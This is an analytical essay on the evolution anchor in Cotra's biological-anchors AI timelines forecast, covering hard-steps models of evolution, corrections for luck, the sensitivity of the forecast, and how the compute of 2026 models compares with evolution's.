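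On the planets that succeed, the steps look much less difficult than they are. Imagine a lock that opens after anything from 0 to 1,000 seconds, with every time equally likely. If we hear only about attempts that took less than 20 seconds, the recorded times are spread evenly between 0 and 20. They look just like those of a lock that never takes longer than 20 seconds. For the same reason, completed hard steps tend to be evenly spaced, whatever their individual difficulty:

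average time of step m = m × T ÷ (N + 1)

The average time left after the last step is T ÷ (N + 1), the same as the average gap between steps. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years, four hard steps would typically come 1.1 billion years apart and leave 1.1 billion years at the end. That remaining time is close to current estimates of how much longer Earth will stay habitable.

The time Earth has left also limits how many hard steps there could have been. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the chance of it evolving as early as it did here is the share of the habitable period already used, raised to the power of the number of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that with seven steps and 1.1 billion years left, only 21% of these planets would have finished so early. Hundreds of hard steps are practically impossible, so luck can't have sped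 up evolution evenly throughout its history. We can't tell from the model whether a particular step usually takes ten times the life of a planet or a trillion times.

### Many planets or one longer run

Dividing 10^41 by the chance of success treats a search over many planets as equivalent to one much larger computation. A comment under Erdil's essay, attributed to the AI researcher John Schulman (not Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author), disputes this. It argues that running many searches in parallel and choosing the best is far less useful than running one search for many times as long, because choosing helps only with what the search can't work out otherwise. The unseen selection of Earth from many planets should therefore add much less to the total than the number of planets suggests.

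Measured in bits, luck contributed little. Picking one planet from 10^20 provides at most 66 bits, compared with about 5 × 10^8 in the constrained part of the human genome. But the time a single search would need to gain those 66 bits depends on whether it could gain them a few at a time, as in the coin example, or only all at once.

Erdil agreed that multiplying by the number of planets was too pessimistic, but replied that nobody knows that number and that it could be arbitrarily large in an infinite universe. Even a correction that grew extremely slowly with the number of planets would then have no upper limit.

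He later found a way to estimate the correction from a model by Hanson and his colleagues. It concerns "grabby" civilisations, which expand and visibly change the space they occupy. Hanson's estimate is that they start about a billion light years apart. Erdil took a cube of that width to contain about 10^20 planets, which implies that a planet has roughly a one in 10^20 chance of producing such a civilisation in 10 billion years. Because the chance grows as T^N, a single planet would have a good chance of success if its time were longer by a factor F, where:

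F^N = 10^20, so F = 10^(20/N)

The correction is therefore about 20/N orders of magnitude. The table applies it to Cotra's total, assuming animal populations stay the same, so computation grows in proportion to time. The last column uses Hanson's estimate of 1.1 billion remaining years to show how well each N fits Earth's timing.

| Hard steps (N) | Extra time needed | 10^41 FLOP becomes | Chance of finishing as early as Earth |
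| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10^20 times | 10^61 | 80% |
| 3 | 5 million times | 5 × 10^47 | 52% |
| 10 | 100 times | 10^43 | 11% |

With one hard step, running evolution for longer helps no more than running it on more planets, so the full penalty of 10^20 applies. Erdil used Hanson's preferred value of about ten steps and concluded that luck might add only a factor of 100, which he considered relatively insignificant. The approximation leaves out some smaller terms. When they are included, the average time to finish ten equally hard steps is about 220 times the time evolution actually took.

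The figure of 10^20 planets seems too high. Sandberg gives about 5 × 10^22 stars for the visible universe, which has a volume of roughly 400,000 cubic billion light years. Erdil's cube would therefore contain about 10^17 stars, so with one planet per star the correction is closer to 17/N.

A more serious problem is that 20/N assumes equally hard steps. Suppose there are two steps, with chances of one in 100 and one in 10^18. Together they give odds of roughly one in 10^20, but a single planet would need about 10^18 times as long to get past the second step, while the formula gives only 10^10. So 20/N is the smallest correction consistent with those odds, and we can't tell from the timing of past steps how much larger the true correction is. If the odds are one in 10^1000, as in Shulman and Bostrom's hard case, even ten equal steps require a correction of 100 orders of magnitude.

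One reader of Erdil's essay wondered whether good and bad luck might cancel out, with perhaps a 10% chance that the anchor is ten times too low and a 10% chance that it is ten times too high. The reply was that bad luck on Earth is hard to reconcile with the absence of visible aliens, because civilisations should be common if evolution usually did better than it did here.

### Was the last step too quick to be hard?

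The correction matters for AI only if some of the luck was in evolving intelligence. Erdil doubts this mainly because hard steps on a successful planet should take hundreds of millions of years each, whereas apes became humans in a few million. For so short a gap to be typical, he argued, there would have to be on the order of 100 hard steps, but then the chance of having a billion habitable years left would be about two in a billion. Shulman and Bostrom conclude from the model only that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our line split from that of chimpanzees.

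The argument depends on when the wait began. A step can occur as soon as its prerequisites are in place, and these may have existed long before there were apes. With N hard steps in a habitable period T, the chance that the last wait was shorter than some length x is:

1 − (1 − x/T)^N

For five steps in 5.5 billion years, this gives:

| Start of the wait | Length of the wait | Chance of a wait this short |
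| --- | --- | --- |
| Split from chimpanzees | 6 million years | 0.5% |
| First hands | 100 million years | 9% |
| Early complex animals | 500 million years | 38% |

The short wait is good evidence that the last step wasn't hard, provided that only an ape-like animal could have taken it, but if many animals could have taken it at any time in the past 500 million years, the wait was not unusually short.

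*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum essay, describes how a hard step could have happened this late. In its model, human intelligence has an easy part, which selection can improve gradually, and a hard part, which appeared through extraordinary luck in a chimpanzee-like ancestor. Until then, a crude substitute had served the same function. Selection then quickly adapted the rest of the brain to the new part. The essay treats hands as the most recent trait that might have been a prerequisite, and 100 million years as long enough to fit the model.

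It also suggests that designing general intelligence from scratch may be intractable. Progress in AI is evidence against this. The selection effect doesn't distort that evidence, because we would be here to observe the result whether or not gradient descent worked.

How luck in earlier steps would affect AI developers depends on which step was lucky. If the difficulty lay in the origin of life or of complex cells, they can ignore it, since computers don't need either. Cotra's count also starts after those steps. But if the unlikely event was the evolution of neurons, or of some feature of early brains that only later made intelligence possible, a re-run might have to repeat it. The speed of the change from apes to humans can't rule out this kind of early luck.

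### The dispute over hard steps

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, made a detailed statistical case for hard steps. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead fixed the list of steps and estimated how long each usually takes. They started by treating every order of magnitude for that time as equally likely, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10^10 billion years, then updated on the fossil dates and corrected for the selection effect.

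With three steps (the origin of life, complex cells and intelligence), the fossil dates changed the probabilities as follows:

| Chance that a planet like Earth completes all three steps | Probability before the dates | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 1 in 100 | 27% | 0.2% |
| More than 1 in 10^12 | 51% | 6% |
| More than 1 in 10^24 | 84% | 30% |

The dates are strong evidence against fast steps, but they don't show whether the steps were slow or extremely slow. The probability given to odds as long as one in 10^24 therefore depends on the starting assumptions. To reach a 50% probability that the chance of success exceeds one in ten, the analysis would have to assume from the outset that average waits are no longer than about 6 billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such limits too restrictive given how little anyone knows about these transitions. They also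 found that adopting the self-indication assumption would reverse their result.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. Steps are called improbable mainly because they seem to have happened only once, and the paper gives two other explanations for that. First, later examples may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils. One group of amoebas acquired its own light-harvesting structures from bacteria about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did, but biologists know of only three such species. If they had died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned of them. Second, the first group to succeed may have filled the niche or changed the environment so that no other group could follow. Humans may have done this to closely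 related species.

Mills and colleagues explain the late arrival of humans by the slow build-up of oxygen. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of Earth's history. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have disproved it.

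Oxygen can explain why humans did not appear earlier than that, but it doesn't show whether they were likely to appear afterwards. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of their model in which the last two steps had to wait for enough oxygen and for vertebrates on land. Fast steps became more plausible, but the probability that the chance of intelligence was below one in 10^12 was still over 60%.

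Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps the hard steps but adds delays while the planet changes. If D is the total time during which the next step is impossible, the last of N steps comes on average at:

(N × T + D) ÷ (N + 1)

Four steps fit best with no delays and a habitable period of 5.7 billion years, but only two or three do with 1.5 billion years of delays. Watson suggests that the earlier steps were oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and the origin of complex cells. He counts the emergence of humans as the last step because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years.

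Erdil's correction is larger if there were fewer hard steps. If Watson is right, and the steps share the one in 10^20 odds equally, the human step alone would increase the anchor from 10^41 FLOP to between 5 × 10^47 and 10^51 FLOP. If Mills and colleagues are right, the anchor may need no correction for luck.

The disagreement continued in 2026. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) examines the genetic code and symbolic language as bottlenecks. These are close to Carter's original pair, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) cites Mills and colleagues' criticism as a weakness of Hanson's model, which is the source of the 20 in Erdil's formula.

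Astronomers may be able to test part of this by looking for oxygen on planets around other stars. Mills and colleagues predict that oxygen-rich atmospheres will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, while Watson expects almost none. A clear detection of oxygen produced by life would suggest that oxygen-producing photosynthesis was not a hard step, but we would learn nothing from it about how often brains like ours evolve.

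## What a different evolution figure would do to AI forecasts

Cotra puts 10% of her forecast's weight on the evolution anchor, 80% on anchors that don't use the evolution figure, and 10% on needing more computation than any anchor predicts, which she treats as no transformative AI this century. According to Epoch AI's guide, the forecast gives an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

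### Moving the anchor to 10^45 and 10^60

A rough version of her model shows how much depends on the figure. On Cotra's projections, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and this improves by about six orders of magnitude before levelling off. If the largest economy grows by 3% a year, 1% of its GDP is about $2.2 trillion in 2100. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the evolution anchor's requirement every two years, up to a total saving of five orders of magnitude. For 2100, that gives:

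4 × 10^23 FLOP per dollar × 2.2 × 10^12 dollars = 9 × 10^35 FLOP

9 × 10^35 × 10^5 = 9 × 10^40 FLOP, measured in 2020 algorithms

This is almost exactly the anchor's median of 10^41, so the anchor alone implies about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. The same steps give 2.5 × 10^37 FLOP for 2052. In the table, the anchor is a bell curve with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, and its centre moves to Erdil's energy limit (10^45) and to Meandering Moose's simulation of molecules (10^60). The last two columns start from the published forecast and change only the 10% that comes from the evolution anchor.

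| Centre of the anchor | Anchor affordable by 2052 | Anchor affordable by 2100 | Median of whole forecast | Whole forecast by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^41 | 24% | 50% | 2052 | 78% |
| 10^45 | 6% | 21% | 2053 | 75% |
| 10^60 | 0% | 0% | 2054 | 73% |

Raising the evolution figure by 19 orders of magnitude delays the median forecast by about two years. The chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive this century rises from 22% to 27%. This increase can't be larger, because the evolution anchor contributes only 5 percentage points to the forecast for 2100. Cutting the anchor's weight to 3%, as Hobbhahn did, and sharing the weight removed among the other anchors would make the median about two years earlier.

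A new figure would matter more if it also changed the weights on the anchors. Someone might be 90% confident that 10^41 FLOP is enough for training only because evolution used that much. If re-running evolution turned out to need 10^60, they would have to reconsider. Cotra thought one could defend a 25% chance that training needs more compute than the evolution anchor. Reducing the weights on all six anchors to allow for this lowers the forecast probability for 2100 from 78% to 65% and moves the median into the 2060s.

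However, one of Cotra's reasons for her 90% doesn't depend on evolution, and would be just as good if evolution had used 10^60 FLOP. A training run of 10^41 FLOP would take almost twenty orders of magnitude more computation than anyone could afford in 2020. It would be enough to train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of the time, on far more data than existing trends suggested it would need. She doubted that even experts could be confident that such a run would fail, since few had ever considered one.

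### Does the upper limit matter?

Karnofsky uses the anchors to set limits on reasonable forecasts, not to pick a date. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He could sympathise with estimates from 25% to 75% for 2060, and from a third to 90% for 2100. The evolution figure supports only the 2100 forecast. His case for 2060 is based on training runs for models ten times the size of a human brain.

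Part of his case for 2100 is that developers will be able to afford as many computations as all animals in history performed. With the inputs above, this is true only if gains from better algorithms are counted. The hardware alone would supply about 9 × 10^35 FLOP, roughly 100,000 times too little to repeat those computations. The forecast therefore assumes that engineers will have found a much more efficient search than natural selection by then.

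Karnofsky's *Replies to Ancient Tweets* mentions a more pessimistic version of Cotra's model, in which hardware improves by only four orders of magnitude and the price of computation takes 3.5 years to halve. This version still gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100, and only the evolution anchor implies a lower probability. The anchor is meant as an upper bound on the computation needed, but here its main effect is to lower the average probability across the anchors.

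Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay. He argued that the amount of computation evolution used can't be used to predict when AI will arrive, because engineers will reach intelligence by a different route and use resources differently. He compared this to forecasting AI by asking when computers will have 20 watts available, which is roughly the power a brain uses. He also pointed to failed forecasts of the same type, such as Moravec's prediction of strong AI around 2010, which was based on when computers would match an estimate of the brain's processing power.

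In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that the record of past forecasts does little to undermine the report, which he regards as one tool for thinking about dates. The 20-watt comparison doesn't defeat his position if 10^41 serves only as an upper bound. The bound holds as long as engineers can find a route that takes no more computation than evolution's, even if the two routes are very different. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against using 10^41 as a central estimate, because evolution's total doesn't show how much less computation engineers will need.

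Two commenters under Karnofsky's reply argued about whether an upper limit on the computation AI would need affects how likely the lower amounts are. The critic asked what would change if brute-force evolution took 10^60 operations instead of 10^43 (the figure the critic used for the report). The defender answered that the probability would be spread more thinly. On this argument, each order of magnitude between current computation and the limit has about a 5% chance of containing the true requirement if there are 20 of them, and about 2.5% if there are 40.

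The defender's rule is that if 10^43 operations are enough for a task and 10^23 are not, one should guess, knowing nothing else, a 50% chance that 10^33 are enough. The critic found this wild, because one can infer little from a slow method about how fast the best method is, and because neural networks might stop improving long before they reach a limit derived from a different algorithm. The defender replied that reductions from 10^40 to 10^30 operations are routine in computer science, and that the running time of one algorithm is often a useful guide to that of another.

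Two textbook problems show that either can be right:

- **Sorting 20 cards.** Trying every order could take 2 × 10^18 attempts. Halfway between one attempt and that number, in orders of magnitude, is about 10^9. A standard method called merge sort needs at most 69 comparisons.
- **Finding the shortest round trip through 20 cities.** There are 6 × 10^16 possible routes, so the halfway point is 2.5 × 10^8. A well-known exact method takes about 4 × 10^8 steps.

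The rule works well for the cities but is wrong by seven orders of magnitude for the cards. Sorting is easy because each comparison permanently settles part of the order, much as the second coin program kept every head it found. A forecaster wants to know whether intelligence is more like the cards or the cities, and can't learn that from the ceiling.

The defender's arithmetic is correct for someone with no other evidence, and the defender offered it only as a starting point. Cotra had other evidence, so in her model the change from 10^41 to 10^60 takes 5 percentage points off the probability by 2100 instead of halving it. The defender also pointed out that estimates based on machine learning cover much of the range up to 10^40, and that a far higher ceiling would make it easier to believe they were all too low. This is a reason for Cotra to raise the 10% she kept for requirements above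 every anchor.

### How the forecast fared

By 2026, Cotra's dates looked too late because effective compute had grown faster than she assumed, not because of her evolution figure. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's analysis of a successor model, compares the 3.6-fold annual growth she assumed with the 10.7-fold growth measured later.

Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency about tripled each year. On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't practise on that task directly. Later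 research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest gains.

The next table shows how much the growth rate matters. It gives the year in which effective compute would reach each amount if it grew at a constant rate from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020, without Cotra's limits on spending and hardware.

| Requirement | Growing 3.6 times a year | Growing 10.7 times a year |
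| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10^34 FLOP (medium-horizon anchor) | 2041 | 2031 |
| 10^41 FLOP | 2052 | 2037 |
| 10^45 FLOP | 2060 | 2041 |
| 10^60 FLOP | 2087 | 2056 |

Neither growth rate could last for decades, so these are not forecasts. But at the observed rate, 10^60 FLOP would arrive only four years later than 10^41 FLOP would at the assumed rate. An error in the annual growth rate compounds every year, unlike an error in the evolution figure, which shifts the target only once. When Crox put the measured growth into the successor model, the model's date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

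Alexander's review gives the evolution figure as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's report gives 10^41. This error doesn't affect his conclusion. He notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast.

Yudkowsky reopened the argument in December 2025 by asking whether anyone who expected AI sooner than the report did had controlled significant funding at Open Philanthropy before ChatGPT. One reply was that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to projects aimed at earlier dates and higher risks than those Yudkowsky attributed to it. Others defended the forecast itself. In 2020 Cotra had projected a billion-dollar training run for 2025. In 2022, a group of forecasters with strong records on other subjects expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and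 didn't expect any run to cost $300 million before 2050.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalled that he had replaced the inputs he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky argued that this counted against the method, because if the same spreadsheet can produce 2030 or 2050, people are choosing the inputs that match what they already believe. Kokotajlo answered that working through the model had changed his beliefs, though he agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions.

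Yudkowsky is right that the spreadsheet gave no way to choose between those dates, but it did show which inputs they depended on. People could later measure one of the most important inputs, the growth of effective compute. Changing the evolution figure could not have produced a median of 2030, since even removing the anchor completely would move the date by only a few years.

Yudkowsky also said that he had advised Cotra to admit that nobody knew, and that he had called her dates too late only because people insisted that he say which way they were wrong. He was right that they were too late, but Alexander points out that Yudkowsky had expected a new approach to AI to overtake the forecast, whereas the existing approach improved faster than Cotra had assumed.

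### The distance from current models to 10^41

Developers rarely publish how much computation they use, so outside estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It estimates 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, from the same year, but marks that figure as speculative.

The best estimates for 2026 models come from reasoning about their size. A contributor to the discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* considers Anthropic's Mythos one of the first models large enough to make good use of 10^27 FLOP. The calculation assumes 1.2 × 10^12 parameters active at a time and 120 tokens of text for each:

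6 × (1.2 × 10^12 parameters) × (1.4 × 10^14 tokens) = 10^27 FLOP

| Training run | FLOP | Orders of magnitude below 10^41 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 10^23 | 18 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 14.3 |
| Mythos (2026) | 10^27 | 14 |
| Largest run likely to be feasible by 2030 | 2 × 10^29 | 11.7 |

The figure for 2030 is from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which examined supplies of chips and electricity. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, 10^27 FLOP now achieves what would have taken about 7 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020. That still leaves a gap of 11 orders of magnitude.

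By Cotra's figures, the world's nervous systems perform 10^27 FLOP in less than two minutes. Yet according to Alexander's 2026 review, models in METR's tests complete tasks that take people hours and are close to completing tasks that take a day. No animal other than humans can do any of these tasks. If we count only the animals in the human line, at about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, the gap narrows but is still nine orders of magnitude.

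### Unnecessary or borrowed?

One explanation for the gap is that natural selection wasted most of evolution's computation in ways that gradient descent avoids. If so, engineers could have closed the gap in other ways too.

The other explanation is that developers used the results of evolution. Language models learn from text written by people with evolved brains and thousands of years of inherited culture. Training a model to imitate a proof doesn't require rediscovering the mathematics or repeating the evolution of a species that does mathematics.

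Some of the borrowed computation is easy to estimate. Suppose a model trains on 10^13 tokens and that each token took a person about a second to write. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, writing them took 10^28 FLOP, ten times as much as the largest training runs. This estimate leaves out the computation the writers needed to learn what they wrote about, much of which they learned from earlier people.

| What the count includes | FLOP |
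| --- | --- |
| Training a leading model in 2026 | 10^27 |
| Writing the text | 10^28 |
| All the thinking of the 10^11 people who have ever lived | 10^35 |
| All nervous systems in the human line | 2 × 10^36 |
| All animal nervous systems | 10^41 |

If this accounting is applied in full, any model trained on human text would have a total above 10^41 by definition, because the whole of evolution went into producing the people who wrote the text. That makes the comparison uninformative. A more useful question is how much computation a developer would need to reach the same abilities without the text.

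Three AI researchers discussed versions of this question in the autumn of 2025. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that language models learn to imitate what people say instead of learning from the consequences of their actions, as animals do. He thinks that understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence. If he is right, models trained on text acquire only the most superficial part of what evolution produced.

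Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within hours, far too soon to have learned by trial and error, so evolution must have built most of the skill into its brain. Developers can't re-run evolution, but Karpathy described pretraining as a "crappy" substitute that gives a model a starting point for later learning.

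Cotra makes a similar point about people in her report. Babies may be born with some grasp of faces, physical objects and the structure of language. She expected engineers to need extra computation to supply these "baked-in priors", which was one reason she set the lifetime anchor so far above the computation one brain performs. A child seems to need little computation to learn partly because the child, like the language model, starts with something that a long search found.

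Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, questioned how much of human ability comes from knowledge built in by evolution. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for seeing and moving, but almost no time to prepare people for mathematics or programming. People still learn those subjects from far fewer examples than models need. Sutskever took this as a sign that people have a better way of learning.

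In his argument, the borrowing explanation has two parts. Text passes on much of what people have discovered, but it may not pass on the way of learning that let them discover it. Cotra thought this way of learning was the main thing a long training process would have to find. A model could therefore have borrowed most of human knowledge while developers still had to find, through training, the part of evolution's result that takes the most computation.

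If human text contains what a transformative model needs, a forecast doesn't have to count the computation that went into producing the text. If the text lacks something the model needs, the two explanations lead to different forecasts. If evolution's search was mostly unnecessary, models should need a similar amount of computation to learn abilities that nobody has written about. If models need less computation than evolution mostly because they learn from human text, the amount should rise sharply as they move beyond what people already know, and estimates like the long-horizon anchor become more relevant again.

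### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Board games are the clearest case of AI learning without human data. The first version of AlphaGo was trained on games by human experts before it played against itself. Its successor was trained without the human games and became stronger, so the human data was not necessary for Go. But Go has exact rules, a clear winner and a board that takes almost no computation to simulate, and few of the problems that animals or scientists face have these features.

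A broader test would be to train a series of models on less and less human text, replacing it with simulated experience, and record how much computation each needs to reach the same score on a fixed set of tasks. Suppose each tenfold cut in text tripled the computation needed. Going from 10^13 tokens to almost none would then multiply it by 3^13, or 1.6 million, raising a 10^27 FLOP run to about 2 × 10^33 FLOP. If each cut instead raised it tenfold, the total would be 10^40 FLOP, close to Cotra's figure for evolution. The real rate might change as more text is removed, but even the first few cuts would show which of these two invented rates is closer. The totals would have to include the computation used to simulate the world, as they would for a re-run of evolution.

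Developers could also train a model only on text from before a certain date, then test whether it can make discoveries that came later. If it needed little extra computation to make them, that would suggest that later text mostly saves time for the models trained on it. This test can't remove what evolution contributed, because the older text also came from human brains.

Sutskever's point suggests measuring how quickly models learn something new to everyone. Researchers could invent a game after a model's training ends and compare how many hours of play the model and a person each need to learn it. Hilton and colleagues estimated that people learn Dota 2 between 100 and 1,000 times more efficiently than networks trained from scratch. If pretrained models closed most of that gap on games unlike anything in their training data, they would seem to have learned from text a way of learning as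 well as knowledge. If they improved only on games that resemble old ones, they would have gained mostly knowledge.
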